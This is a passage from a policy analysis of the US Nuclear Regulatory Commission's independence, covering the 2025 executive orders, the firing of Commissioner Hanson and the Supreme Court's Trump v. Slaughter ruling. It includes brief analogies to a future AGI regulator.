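The full Senate never voted on the new term. Democrats and their allies held 51 of the 100 seats, so they could lose only one vote if every Republican opposed him, as E&E News' anonymous source expected. HuffPost's *Senate Backlash Forces Biden To Drop Nuclear Regulator Nominee* (2024) reported that as many as four senators on the Democratic side, including Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, planned to oppose him or would not promise their support. The nomination lapsed at the end of 2023, and Biden gave up on it.

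Baran's departure left the commission with two Democrats and two Republicans. The Republicans could then use a tied vote to block measures that the Democrats would previously have passed, but they needed a Democrat's vote to pass their own. The fifth seat stayed empty until January 2025. The American Nuclear Society reported that Ted Nordhaus, who heads the Breakthrough Institute, called the outcome "a watershed". That seems a fair description of the politics. The vacancy's effect on the NRC's decisions is harder to judge, because within months Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which pushed the agency in the same direction.

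The Senate refused Baran another term when his ended, so it did not have to dismiss him or show that he had neglected his duty. Any commissioner who wanted another term could see that they might lose the job because of their voting record. Limiting commissioners to a single term would protect them from this pressure, but it would also remove one of the few occasions when elected officials judge their work.

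### Political influence on enforcement

Research suggests that appointments are the strongest tool of political control over agencies. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven federal agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations. All seven responded to political pressure, and appointments had more effect than budget changes, new laws, reorganisations or signals from Congress. The study covers only one change of president, but Baran's case fits its result.

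Gordon and Hafer's *Flexing Muscle* (2005) comes closest to testing whether companies' political influence weakens NRC oversight. They theorize that a company's political spending shows a regulator that the company is willing to fight decisions through politicians. In this theory, the regulator monitors the company less to avoid some of those fights, which lets the company comply less. Gordon and Hafer compared NRC inspection data for 63 privately operated plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence that large donors complied less than small ones and that the NRC nevertheless monitored them less. They found weaker support for a second prediction, that companies with publicly visible problems reduce their political spending.

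Gordon and Hafer's evidence of congressional pressure is indirect, because they measured companies' spending rather than letters or phone calls from members of Congress. But if their explanation is right, members of Congress don't have to intervene, because the NRC expects that they might and adjusts its inspections beforehand. Congressional oversight could then help the industry capture the agency, as well as help expose that capture.

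### Explanation without instruction

Before 2025, the NRC had to explain itself often and to many people, but only Congress as a whole could give it a binding order, by passing a law. The NRC's *Congressional Affairs* page describes routine reports on its licensing work that it sends to the appropriations subcommittees twice a year. A president couldn't order the NRC to grant a licence, or fire a commissioner for refusing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance notes that the White House reviewed most agencies' draft rules but not the NRC's.

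In practice, a threat to eliminate 700 jobs is close to an instruction, but it may be harder to hold anyone responsible for it, because the agency can present its response as its own decision. A president who gives an order in public at least takes responsibility for it. That accountability is a better argument for presidential control than the claim that the NRC took the choice of acceptable risk away from voters, because Congress could define "adequate protection" at any time. Congress has rewritten the NRC's duties more than once, and each time it has left that choice to the commissioners.

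## The 2025 executive orders and what the NRC did with them

President Trump ended the NRC's exemption from White House review in February 2025, without asking Congress to change the agency's statute. A president can steer an independent agency by choosing its chair, requiring it to clear draft rules with his staff, setting deadlines for it and giving some of its work to departments he controls. He still can't license a reactor himself, but he can influence the rules the NRC uses to decide which reactors get a licence.

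### White House review of draft rules

Trump imposed the review through Executive Order 14215, "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies". The reviewers work in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the president's budget office that examines cabinet departments' rules under a 1993 executive order. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) explains that the NRC must now send OIRA its planned rules and guidance. If OIRA considers a rule significant, it reviews the draft before the NRC can publish it for comment, and again before the rule becomes final. Executive Order 14215 also forbids officials to take legal positions that contradict the president or the attorney general.

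In January 2026, the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, which represents state and local radiation officials, sent the NRC its views on LNT and ALARA. Nieh (2026), the NRC's chair, replied in February that because of Trump's order, "how and when the NRC engages stakeholders is different from the past". Nieh added that draft rules were "currently nonpublic" and that the group could comment once the NRC had published them.

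This was a loss for the group's members. Many of them work for states that license radioactive materials themselves, so they know how the rules work in practice. When the NRC wrote Part 53, its newest licensing route, it released early wording and discussed it in public before making a formal proposal. An agency can change its mind more easily at that stage than after the White House has cleared a draft.

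The public also had little time to study the proposals. On 27 July 2026, eight were open for comment, including one of 553 pages. In June the Nuclear Innovation Alliance had asked the commissioners to hold a public meeting on the whole programme. Nieh (2026) replied in July that the commission had planned one but had decided to rely on staff meetings about each rule instead. Those meetings could explain a single proposal well, but they gave the commissioners no occasion to discuss in public how the changes would work together.

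In August the NRC issued a rule that lets it skip the 30-day comment period it had allowed after adopting certain rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also objected to this change.

As a safeguard, the 1993 order that governs White House review requires agencies to disclose any changes they made at OIRA's request. But outsiders learn of these changes only after the draft is published, and the disclosure doesn't show what the NRC left out because it expected an objection. An AGI safety board would be open to the same influence unless its statute said who could review its draft rules.

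### What Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", on 23 May 2025. Its text in the Federal Register opens by saying that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without considering the harm that caution did to the country. The order sets a national goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, while keeping the US's "leading reputation for nuclear safety".

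The order also requires the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security, in addition to safety, health and the environment, when it makes licensing decisions. A reviewer might now weigh a reactor's strategic value against a doubt about its design. But the Atomic Energy Act still requires the NRC to find that a reactor provides adequate protection, and the order applies only so far as the law allows.

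Trump also told the NRC to reorganise itself in consultation with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his cost-cutting programme. The agency had to cut staff, although it could expand some functions, such as licensing new reactors. It had to assign at least 20 officials to write new rules. It also had to shrink the ACRS, its committee of outside experts, to the legal minimum.

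The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one can keep running. The clock starts at the first required step and stops only if the applicant is at fault. To enforce the limits, the NRC must cap the hourly fees it can recover.

Suppose staff discover a serious problem in month 17 that isn't the applicant's fault. They could approve the reactor despite their doubts, refuse it, or miss the deadline. The order doesn't require approval, so a strict deadline could hurt a developer whose design needs a few more months of review. But the NRC is under pressure to quadruple nuclear capacity, which gives it more reason to approve than to refuse.

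Trump's most ambitious instruction to the NRC was to rewrite its regulations and guidance. He gave it nine months to publish proposals and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish. He specified much of the content, including looser radiation standards, simpler hearings, mass licensing of very small reactors and strict limits on the NRC's power to demand design changes during construction. Good evidence supports limiting those changes, since they were one of the clearer ways regulation had raised costs.

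### Reactors that other departments approve

On the same day, Trump signed three other orders on nuclear power. One required the Department of Energy to start a pilot programme for reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of having three reactors achieve a sustained nuclear reaction by 4 July 2026. Another required the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028. The last covered fuel, financing and the workforce.

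The pilot programme lets a company build its first reactor with the Energy Department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. The president can dismiss the energy secretary at will. The department also promotes nuclear power, so the arrangement brings back some of the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974.

A company still needs NRC approval before it can sell the design commercially. Trump therefore ordered the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense departments had tested. Under the order, NRC reviews of these designs "shall focus solely" on risks from their new uses, and not revisit risks that the other department had already addressed. Taken literally, this would have bound the NRC to another department's safety judgment.

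The rule the NRC announced on 22 October 2026 is milder. It lets an applicant cite an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, as evidence that a design's safety features work. But the applicant must show how that authorisation meets the NRC's own requirements and address any differences in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. In explaining the rule, the NRC also paraphrased Trump's order in softer terms, writing that its reviews "should" focus solely on new risks, where Trump had written "shall".

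The NRC called the rule the first major change to its reactor regulations completed under the order, in an announcement carried by Newsroom America (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The agency had received 136 comments and responded by stating more clearly that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement.

Guidance on the new route took effect on 23 November, the deadline. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026), the guidance is voluntary and covers only some of the NRC's requirements. The rule could still save a company a lot of work, since the company need not repeat tests the NRC accepts. How far NRC staff question DOE's or DOW's conclusions will depend on the first few applications.

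### A smaller role for the ACRS

The NRC followed the order much more closely when it cut back the ACRS. It published the change on 17 November 2026 as a direct final rule, a shortened procedure for changes it expects to be uncontroversial. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

According to Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, the committee will no longer review every licence renewal, and 85 are coming. It will need the commissioners' approval to start its own general safety studies, and it will lose its power to make the NRC answer its proposals for new rules within 90 days. Emergency planning, security and routine radiation protection will fall outside its scope. The commissioners can still ask for its advice on an unusual renewal.

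Gayed argues that the committee had become a second regulator, checking work that the NRC's staff had already finished. That fairly describes some renewals, where the plant has run for decades and the issues are familiar. But the NRC estimates that each renewal will need only 87.5 fewer hours of review, or about 7,400 hours for all 85. That total is less than a tenth of the hours staff spend on an average combined licence. The committee's reviews of the NRC's safety research, done every three years, account for a much larger saving of 73,100 hours.

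The committee's loss of the power to start its own studies matters more than the lost renewals. An outside committee is most useful when it raises a subject the agency would rather avoid, as this one did over the Lake Erie reactor in 1956. Under the new rule, the commissioners will decide whether the committee can study such a subject.

Greg Halnon, who chairs the ACRS, supported the change. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes him calling it "reflective of our mission". His support carries some weight, although the commission appoints the committee's members. The committee had already narrowed its work. PRIA's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* reports that the notice for its July meeting limited it to duties required by statute, novel issues and anything else the commissioners requested.

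### What the NRC finished by the deadline

In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on target to meet the 23 November deadline (Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*), though they had already missed the nine-month deadline for nearly all of their proposals. In September, Nieh told Reuters that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

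The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 28 rules in the programme on 1 September. By the deadline, the NRC had issued at least nine of them in final form:

- procedural changes in November 2025
- expiry dates for some old regulations, and a separate rule on aircraft impacts
- freedom of information
- mandatory hearings
- foreign ownership of reactors
- fees
- designs tested by the Energy or War departments
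- contested hearings

Three smaller rules, on exports, advisory committees and exemptions for radioactive materials, were due to be published between the end of July and the end of September. Even if all three stayed on schedule, the NRC would have finished only 12 of the 28. The ACRS rule had been published but was not in force. The other 15 had target dates in 2027, eight of them on 31 March and the latest in October.

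The table sets Trump's main instructions against the results in early December 2026. Its dates for unfinished rules come from the September list.

| Instruction | What the NRC did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify public hearings | Set completion dates for contested hearings | Final |
| Enforce deadlines through fee caps | Proposed caps on some fees in March | Fee rule in effect since August |
| Speed up designs tested by other departments | Let applicants cite earlier authorisations | Final, but softened |
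| Reduce inspection burdens | Cut routine inspection hours by more than a third | Adopted |
| Shrink the ACRS | Ended mandatory reviews of renewals | Published, effective February 2027 |
| License very small reactors in large numbers | Proposed a separate route in May | Late, due January 2027 |
| Loosen security rules | Proposed changes in June | Late, due January 2027 |
| Revise environmental reviews | Proposed changes in July | Late, due February 2027 |
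| Reconsider LNT and ALARA | Proposed dropping ALARA but kept the linear model | Late, due February 2027 |
| Rewrite other reactor rules | Published large proposals in July and September | Late, due February and March 2027 |
| Reorganise the agency | Reorganised its offices | Related rule late, due March 2027 |

The NRC dropped very little. Its March list, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, includes a rule on barring firms from government business that had disappeared from the September list. The NRC withdrew part of its rule on expiry dates in January, then dealt with aircraft impacts separately in April.

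Most of the finished rules concern procedure, and the rules that matter most for safety are among the late ones. Patel (2026) wrote in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the 553-page July proposal on reactor licensing and siting might be the most consequential change of its kind in a generation. The proposal would streamline construction and siting and give companies more ways to base their safety case on estimates of risk.

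The September proposal adds 339 pages. According to *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026), plants would have to report fewer non-emergency events and could staff their control rooms more flexibly. The NRC would also change its earthquake requirements, and its approvals of standard designs would no longer expire. The changes would apply to existing plants as well as new ones, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

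The Nuclear Innovation Alliance generally supported the September proposal but worried about the loss of some reports. Reports of minor events can reveal a problem before it causes an accident, and the NRC already plans fewer hours of inspection. If it cuts both reports and inspections, it will have less information about whether either cut was a mistake.

White House review caused part of the delay. OIRA took an average of 70 days to review each NRC rule, so two average reviews would take up about a quarter of the 18 months. Individual reviews ranged from 11 days for the proposal on designs tested by other departments to 211 days for one on fusion machines.

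The NRC and OIRA both delayed the environmental rule. In December 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 2 January 2026 as the expected date for the proposal and 24 June for the final rule. The draft didn't reach OIRA until 20 March, 11 weeks after the expected publication date. OIRA's review, which Trump had added while ordering the NRC to work faster, then took 104 days, and the proposal came out on 7 July.

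### Staff losses and new licences

The NRC began this work with many senior posts empty. The order told it to cut staff further and encouraged it to move people toward licensing. In a review marking the order's first anniversary, the NRC (2026) called itself "restructured" and "built for speed" but did not say how many people had left. That number matters because the agency was losing experienced managers while rewriting its rules and reviewing more applications.

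The anniversary review is much more specific about what the NRC approved between May 2025 and May 2026:

- It renewed the licences of 18 reactors, which together produce nearly 17,000 megawatts, for another 20 years each.
- It finished one of those renewals, for the Robinson plant in South Carolina, in under 12 months, its fastest ever.
- It issued the construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor.
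- It granted the first licence for a commercial factory making TRISO fuel, small coated particles of uranium meant for advanced reactors.
- It approved the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan, the first time it had let a plant return to service from decommissioning.

The Robinson renewal met the order's one-year limit, and the Kemmerer permit took 18 months. These are good results for an agency with so many vacancies. Nieh called the order "the catalyst", but that gives it too much credit, because much of the work was well under way by May 2025. The NRC approved the Palisades restart two months after Trump signed the order, but its review had begun in 2023. The order's effect will be easier to judge from applications filed after it.

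### Democratic correction or pressure on safety

Supporters see the orders as an elected president making a slow agency do what Congress had already told it to. Trump quotes the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 in support of his order, and the commissioners had often been slow to vote on staff proposals. Trump also gave his instructions publicly and under his own name, so voters know whom to blame if the instructions turn out badly.

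One can defend White House review in similar terms. Cabinet departments have worked under it for decades, and many of them also regulate dangerous things. David Curtis, a senior NRC manager, said in March that agencies needed to be "in lockstep as a federal government" so that companies and the public would understand the rules. He also said the commissioners had had enough time to make responsible decisions and keep their independence.

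The ADVANCE Act supports the orders' general aim better than their details. Congress asked for efficiency, but it didn't say that LNT lacked a scientific basis, that 18 months was enough for any type of reactor or that the NRC should accept another department's safety findings. Trump decided those things, and the last two are partly questions of engineering. The direction of the rules was also settled in advance. The NRC described every rule in its regulatory plan except the annual fee schedule as deregulatory, although a neutral review of decades of regulations would probably have found a few that needed to be stricter.

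The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security think tank, said in September 2026 that the orders had compromised the NRC's "political independence and oversight authority", partly because the agency had to submit its rules to the White House. Nieh rejected this in his interview with Reuters, saying "We make and we own our regulatory decisions" and that the NRC follows the administration's general policies "like all executive branch agencies".

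Nieh may well be right about decisions on particular reactors, since there is no public evidence that the White House has told the NRC to approve one. But the think tank complained about rules, which determine what a reviewer can ask of an applicant. By comparing the NRC to other executive agencies, Nieh also concedes much of the think tank's point, because Congress designed the NRC to differ from them in this respect.

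Some people who want more reactors share part of the concern. Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, praised the NRC's progress in testimony to a House committee in January but stressed the importance of protecting its integrity and the public's trust. Developers have a commercial reason to agree, because customers and neighbours may not accept a licence they think the White House dictated.

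### Where the NRC gave way

The NRC complied most readily on procedure. It shortened hearings, cut inspections and narrowed the ACRS's work much as Trump had asked. It complied less where it had to make a finding about safety or defend a scientific claim. It kept LNT, which Trump had called unsound, and it refused to treat another department's approval as settling whether a reactor was safe. Trump's order had called the 18-month limit a maximum, but Nieh described it as a timeline "we are challenging ourselves to meet" and said the NRC would take longer if safety required it.

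It would be too strong to call this defiance, because OIRA cleared both the radiation proposal and the rule on tested designs, and the White House could have objected to them then. The missed deadline was not resistance either, because much of the delay came from OIRA and from the size of the task.

The more likely explanation is legal. Anyone entitled to challenge a rule in court can ask why the NRC abandoned a position it had defended a few years earlier, and a president's order isn't a scientific reason. The Atomic Energy Act also requires the NRC itself to find that a reactor is safe enough, and an executive order can't remove that duty. Almost nothing in the statute protects the length of a hearing, the number of inspection hours or the committee's power to choose its own subjects, so the NRC could give those up without having to show that reactors would be just as safe.

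## The firing of a commissioner and the end of removal protection

Congress had also protected the commissioners' jobs, and that protection broke down much faster. On 13 June 2025, three weeks after signing his order to overhaul the NRC, President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson. The law allowed this only for stated causes such as neglect of duty, and Trump alleged none. No earlier president had fired an NRC commissioner.

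Hanson, a Democrat who chaired the commission under President Biden, joined it in 2020 after Trump nominated him. Biden renominated him in 2024, and a large bipartisan majority in the Senate approved a term running to June 2029.

Trent Morse, the deputy director of the White House personnel office, emailed Hanson at 6:15 on a Friday evening to say that his position "is terminated, effective immediately". Morse thanked him for his service in the only other sentence and gave no reason for the dismissal. Maize reproduces the email in *Trump fires NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson*.

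The White House spokeswoman who talked about leaders "rowing in the same direction" also said that Trump "reserves the right to remove employees within his own Executive Branch". Morgan Lewis notes that Hanson had opposed several of the administration's actions, but the spokeswoman didn't say whether that was why Trump fired him. Her remark about employees was a claim about the Constitution. Russell Vought, who runs the president's budget office, had made the same claim more bluntly the previous November when he said that "there are no independent agencies", and if that is right, Trump didn't need a reason to fire Hanson.

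Hanson said that Trump had fired him "without cause, contrary to existing law and longstanding precedent" (Behr 2025, *White House fires NRC commissioner*). He had not sued when Utility Dive covered the firing that month, and no later lawsuit is known. Members of at least eight other agencies sued over their dismissals, so the courts decided the legal question in those cases.

### Objections from both sides

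Several groups that want more reactors objected as strongly as the safety critics did. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance said the firing went against law and precedent and would hurt American companies trying to sell reactors abroad. The American Nuclear Society (2025) warned that "arbitrary removal" of commissioners created uncertainty that could delay new plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, did not comment.

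Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute had welcomed Trump's orders in May, but he worried that a smaller commission would slow down the reforms. The institute's analysis of voting records found that a full commission was nearly twice as efficient as one with three members. The quorum is three, so any member of a three-member commission can stop a vote by refusing to take part.

The slowdown these groups feared doesn't show up in the licensing figures, probably because career staff can continue their reviews while the commission is short of members.

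Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, said Hanson had already been making the changes Congress ordered in 2024. *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership* (Behr, 2025) also quotes Richard Meserve, the chair who had defended the NRC over Davis-Besse. Meserve said people would now ask whether politics had "infected" the agency's safety decisions; that doubt is harmful even if every decision is sound.

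Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists feared that reviews would become a "rubber stamp process". Beyond Nuclear, which opposes nuclear power, however, criticized Hanson in *Trump Fires NRC Commissioner Who Chaired Agency Under Biden* (2025), saying he had "consistently voted against the public interest" and citing his votes against its challenges to two nuclear waste storage sites.

### A Republican majority 18 months early

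Hanson's departure left two Democrats and two Republicans. Chair David Wright's term expired on 30 June, before the Senate had voted on a new term for him, and Annie Caputo, the other Republican, resigned in July. She had planned to stay until Wright returned, but Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports that at one point only Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, both Democrats, were left. If so, the commission had too few members to vote on anything, though it would have had enough if Hanson had still been there.

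In November the Senate confirmed Ho Nieh for the rest of Hanson's term by 66 votes to 32, with fifteen Democrats in favor, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who had joined in condemning "Trump's lawlessness" when Hanson was fired, supported advancing Nieh's nomination and called him "an expert and professional". Whitehouse had good reason to want a competent commissioner, but filling the seat also made the firing harder to undo.

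Douglas Weaver took Caputo's seat in December. He had started at the NRC as an engineer, qualified as a resident inspector and later became a vice president at the reactor maker Westinghouse. The NRC (2026) announced in June that he had taken the oath again, for a term ending in 2031.

Weaver's arrival gave Republicans three of the five seats. If Hanson had stayed, Democrats would have kept their majority until Crowell's term ended in June 2027, so the firing gave Republicans control about 18 months sooner.

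Camacho reports that more than 260 employees also left during Wright's year as chair, and that the NRC replaced its general counsel and its executive director for operations.

### What the courts had said before 2026

The Constitution lets Congress impeach officials but includes no other rule for removing them. It gives "the executive Power" to the president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". For a century, the Supreme Court has been working out what these clauses mean for officials a president wants to fire.

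*Myers v. United States* (1926) arose after President Wilson fired Frank Myers, a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled for the government. He reasoned that a president can't carry out the laws alone and so must be able to remove the people who do it for him.

Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The Court said that Humphrey, unlike a postmaster, exercised no executive power, because the FTC had none. It called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning it filled in the details of statutes and decided cases. Congress could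 therefore protect commissioners from dismissal except for stated causes. Humphrey had died by then and his executor was suing for his unpaid salary, so the ruling reinstated no one.

Congress relied on that decision when it set up the NRC. The removal clause it wrote in 1974 lists the same three causes as the FTC's.

Later decisions weakened the theory behind *Humphrey's*. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 it struck down an arrangement in which only officials with job protection could remove other officials who had it. In *Seila Law* (2020) it ruled that Congress could not give job protection to the single director of a consumer finance agency. On that reasoning, a single nuclear administrator could not have had job protection either, but protection for the members of a five-member commission still seemed legally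 safe.

In May 2025, about three weeks before Hanson's dismissal, the Court issued an interim order in *Trump v. Wilcox*. It let Trump keep Gwynne Wilcox off the National Labor Relations Board while her lawsuit continued, because the Court thought the government would probably show that the board had considerable executive power. The order was temporary and left *Humphrey's* in place, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* explained, so Morgan Lewis went too far in describing it as a ruling that the protections were unconstitutional. On the day Trump fired Hanson, a federal judge ordered the reinstatement of three product safety commissioners whom Trump had also fired.

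Hanson's firing therefore broke the statute as written, and the leading precedent still upheld such statutes. But the *Wilcox* order was already a sign that the precedent might not last.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the argument over the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, telling her that her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. A district court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled for Trump, six to three.

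Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned much as Taft had. In his view, the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so officials who use that power are using the president's, and he can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments and treated the power to remove their heads as already belonging to the president.

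That left the question of whether the FTC uses executive power. Roberts defined the term broadly enough to cover any agency that "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them in-house, and sues in federal court. Roberts held that all of this was executive, and said the case was "not a close" one. He wrote that all that remained of *Humphrey's* was the point that an agency with no executive power might be exempt, and the Court overruled anything more that might be left of it.

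Roberts also argued that when a president controls an agency, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that insulating an agency from the president doesn't free it from politics, because Congress tends to gain the influence the president loses. The NRC's history supports this claim, since a threat from Senate appropriators in 1998 helped speed up its inspection reforms. The argument about blame works less well for reactor safety, because an accident may come long after the president responsible has left office.

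Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, began her dissent by listing work that Congress and presidents had agreed to keep away from partisan politics, starting with the management of nuclear energy. She wrote that the Constitution doesn't give presidents unlimited power to remove officials, and that Alexander Hamilton had told voters during the ratification debate that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint". Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887, and presidents of both parties had signed the laws. Roberts replied that Hamilton later took the opposite view, and that popularity doesn't make a practice constitutional.

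Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but was uneasy that presidents would now also have these agencies' powers to write rules and decide cases. Congress, he wrote, had perhaps granted those powers only because it believed that presidents would not control the agencies.

On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court kept job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook* because of the central bank's unusual history. In *Slaughter*, it did not decide whether judges on specialist courts such as the Tax Court can keep such protection. It also didn't settle whether a president can directly fire lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency's leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

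### Rules, licences, hearings and fines

The Court did not rule on the NRC, whose removal clause is still in the statute. Whether a court would enforce the clause depends on how closely the NRC's work resembles the FTC's.

The NRC's rule-making is very similar to the FTC's. Roberts pointed to the FTC's job of deciding what counts as an "unfair or deceptive" practice, a phrase that Congress left vague. The NRC likewise decides what "adequate protection" means whenever it sets a dose limit or determines what a reactor's designer must prove.

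None of the FTC powers in the ruling exactly matches licensing, because the FTC doesn't license businesses. But when the NRC decides whether a company may build or run a reactor, it applies a statute to a private party, which is how Roberts described executive power. A board that licensed AGI systems would also be applying a statute to private parties.

The commissioners' best argument for removal protection would be that they hear appeals from the NRC's licensing boards. In 1958 the Supreme Court protected members of a commission from removal when their only job was to decide compensation claims from the Second World War. But NRC commissioners also write rules and direct policy, and Chief Justice Roberts counted even the FTC's in-house cases as executive.

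Fines and shutdown orders are plainly enforcement. Unlike the FTC, which can go to court itself, the NRC has to ask the attorney general to sue a company that won't pay a fine. This one difference doesn't help the commissioners much, because it means the president's own appointee already controls part of the process.

Most lawyers who have looked at the question think the Supreme Court's ruling covers NRC commissioners. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) said that the NRC performs "precisely the kind of functions" the Court assigned to the president. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats the ruling as covering NRC commissioners "by extension". The Congressional Research Service says more cautiously that protections like the NRC's appear to be "on precarious legal footing".

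Jud Mathews, a law professor at Penn State, goes furthest, writing in The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) that the NRC is no longer independent. He concludes that it couldn't claim an exception because its work is so technical and dangerous, since the Court asked what powers an agency has, not how much skill they require. The NRC also has no history going back to the founding.

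Mathews is very probably right about how a court would rule. A commissioner fired by a president could still sue, but would have little hope of winning. Within days of the *Slaughter* decision, a judge told Jocelyn Samuels, a former member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, to explain why her lawsuit should continue (Employment Law Worldview's *Supreme Court Decision May Cement Presidential Control Over the NLRB* (2026)).

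The law is less certain for people below the commissioners. The commission appoints the judges on its licensing boards, and they might count as the kind of lower-ranking official whose status the Court left open. The outside experts on the ACRS have a better claim to be exempt, because they only give advice.

The quorum requirement now gives commissioners some of the protection that the removal clause used to provide. Trump could fire both Democrats and the three Republicans could still vote, but a president who fired three commissioners would leave the NRC unable to issue a rule until the Senate confirmed a new one. The FTC did not face this constraint and kept operating with two members, both Republicans.

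The ruling will also help Trump's successors. Nieh's term ends in 2029, Wright's in 2030 and Weaver's in 2031. A Democrat who became president in January 2029 could remove all three commissioners on the first day, instead of waiting for their seats to open one at a time as the old rules required. Nuclear companies plan over decades, so they may come to prefer the slower system.

### What the protection had been worth

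For 50 years no president tested the NRC's removal clause, so it is hard to say how much the clause protected commissioners. Presidents may have left commissioners alone because they expected to lose in court. They may also have followed a norm of restraint that can exist without a law, because they thought firing a safety regulator over policy was wrong or would look bad.

Gorsuch gives the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Congress never wrote a removal clause for it, yet presidents generally treated its members as if Congress had. This suggests that much of the members' protection came from presidents' restraint. But judges also assumed that those members had legal protection, so the custom may have depended on *Humphrey's*.

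A removal clause protects commissioners mainly by making presidents reluctant to fire them. When the president ignored the clause and fired Hanson, Hanson lost his office within minutes, and his only remedy was to sue. Slaughter did sue, and the final ruling came 15 months after her firing. Even if she had won, she would have been out of office for much of that time.

Removal protection did not guarantee commissioners a new term; the Senate denied Jeff Baran one. It also did not guarantee courage, since all five commissioners were protected in 2010 when two of them declined to vote on the Yucca Mountain review.

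The threat of dismissal hasn't silenced everyone since, though nobody can count the objections that commissioners decided not to raise. Burns said in June 2025 that people around the NRC expected its other Democrats to follow Hanson out, but nine months later Crowell and Marzano published their doubts about the inspection cuts. Wright told members of Congress in September 2025 that he had pushed back when an Energy Department lawyer suggested the NRC would "rubber-stamp" that department's reactor approvals. He lost the chair four months later, though there is no evidence that his objection was the reason.

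Mathews argues that nuclear accidents are now more likely than before *Slaughter*, unless others make up for the lost independence. He is probably right that the ruling raised the risk, since a commissioner who can be fired over one vote has less reason to hold up an unsafe licence. But the ruling may have changed less than he implies. While the removal clause was still formally in force, Trump had already fired Hanson, the White House was reviewing the NRC's draft rules, and the commission had cut its inspections.

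Mathews also thinks insurers will charge reactor owners much more now that the regulator is weaker. Their prices would be a useful test of his argument, because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. He places some hope in the courts too, though they can act only after someone sues. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading, so a president can't simply order the NRC to adopt a convenient one.

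Nieh, who holds Hanson's old seat, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would stay "100 percent" committed to the NRC's independent safety mission. In June 2026, less than three weeks before the ruling, he said the agency shared the administration's aim of faster licensing but was not compromising on safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He may well mean it, but the president could fire him for voting against something the president badly wanted.

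## Nuclear regulators abroad: what more or less independence changed

The American record alone can't show whether independence makes reactors safer, because the NRC's legal position hardly changed between 1975 and 2025. Other countries have changed their regulators' positions more. Japan made its regulator far more independent after the Fukushima accident, and Canada's government removed the head of its regulator in a dispute over a single reactor. France gave its regulator independence in 2006 and reorganised it in 2025.

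### Japan before the accident

Japan's main nuclear regulator in 2011 was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministry also promoted nuclear power, so Japan still had much the same conflict of roles that had led Congress to split up the AEC. Staff moved between NISA and the ministry's other offices, so an official who was strict with the utilities might soon be working for the people promoting nuclear power.

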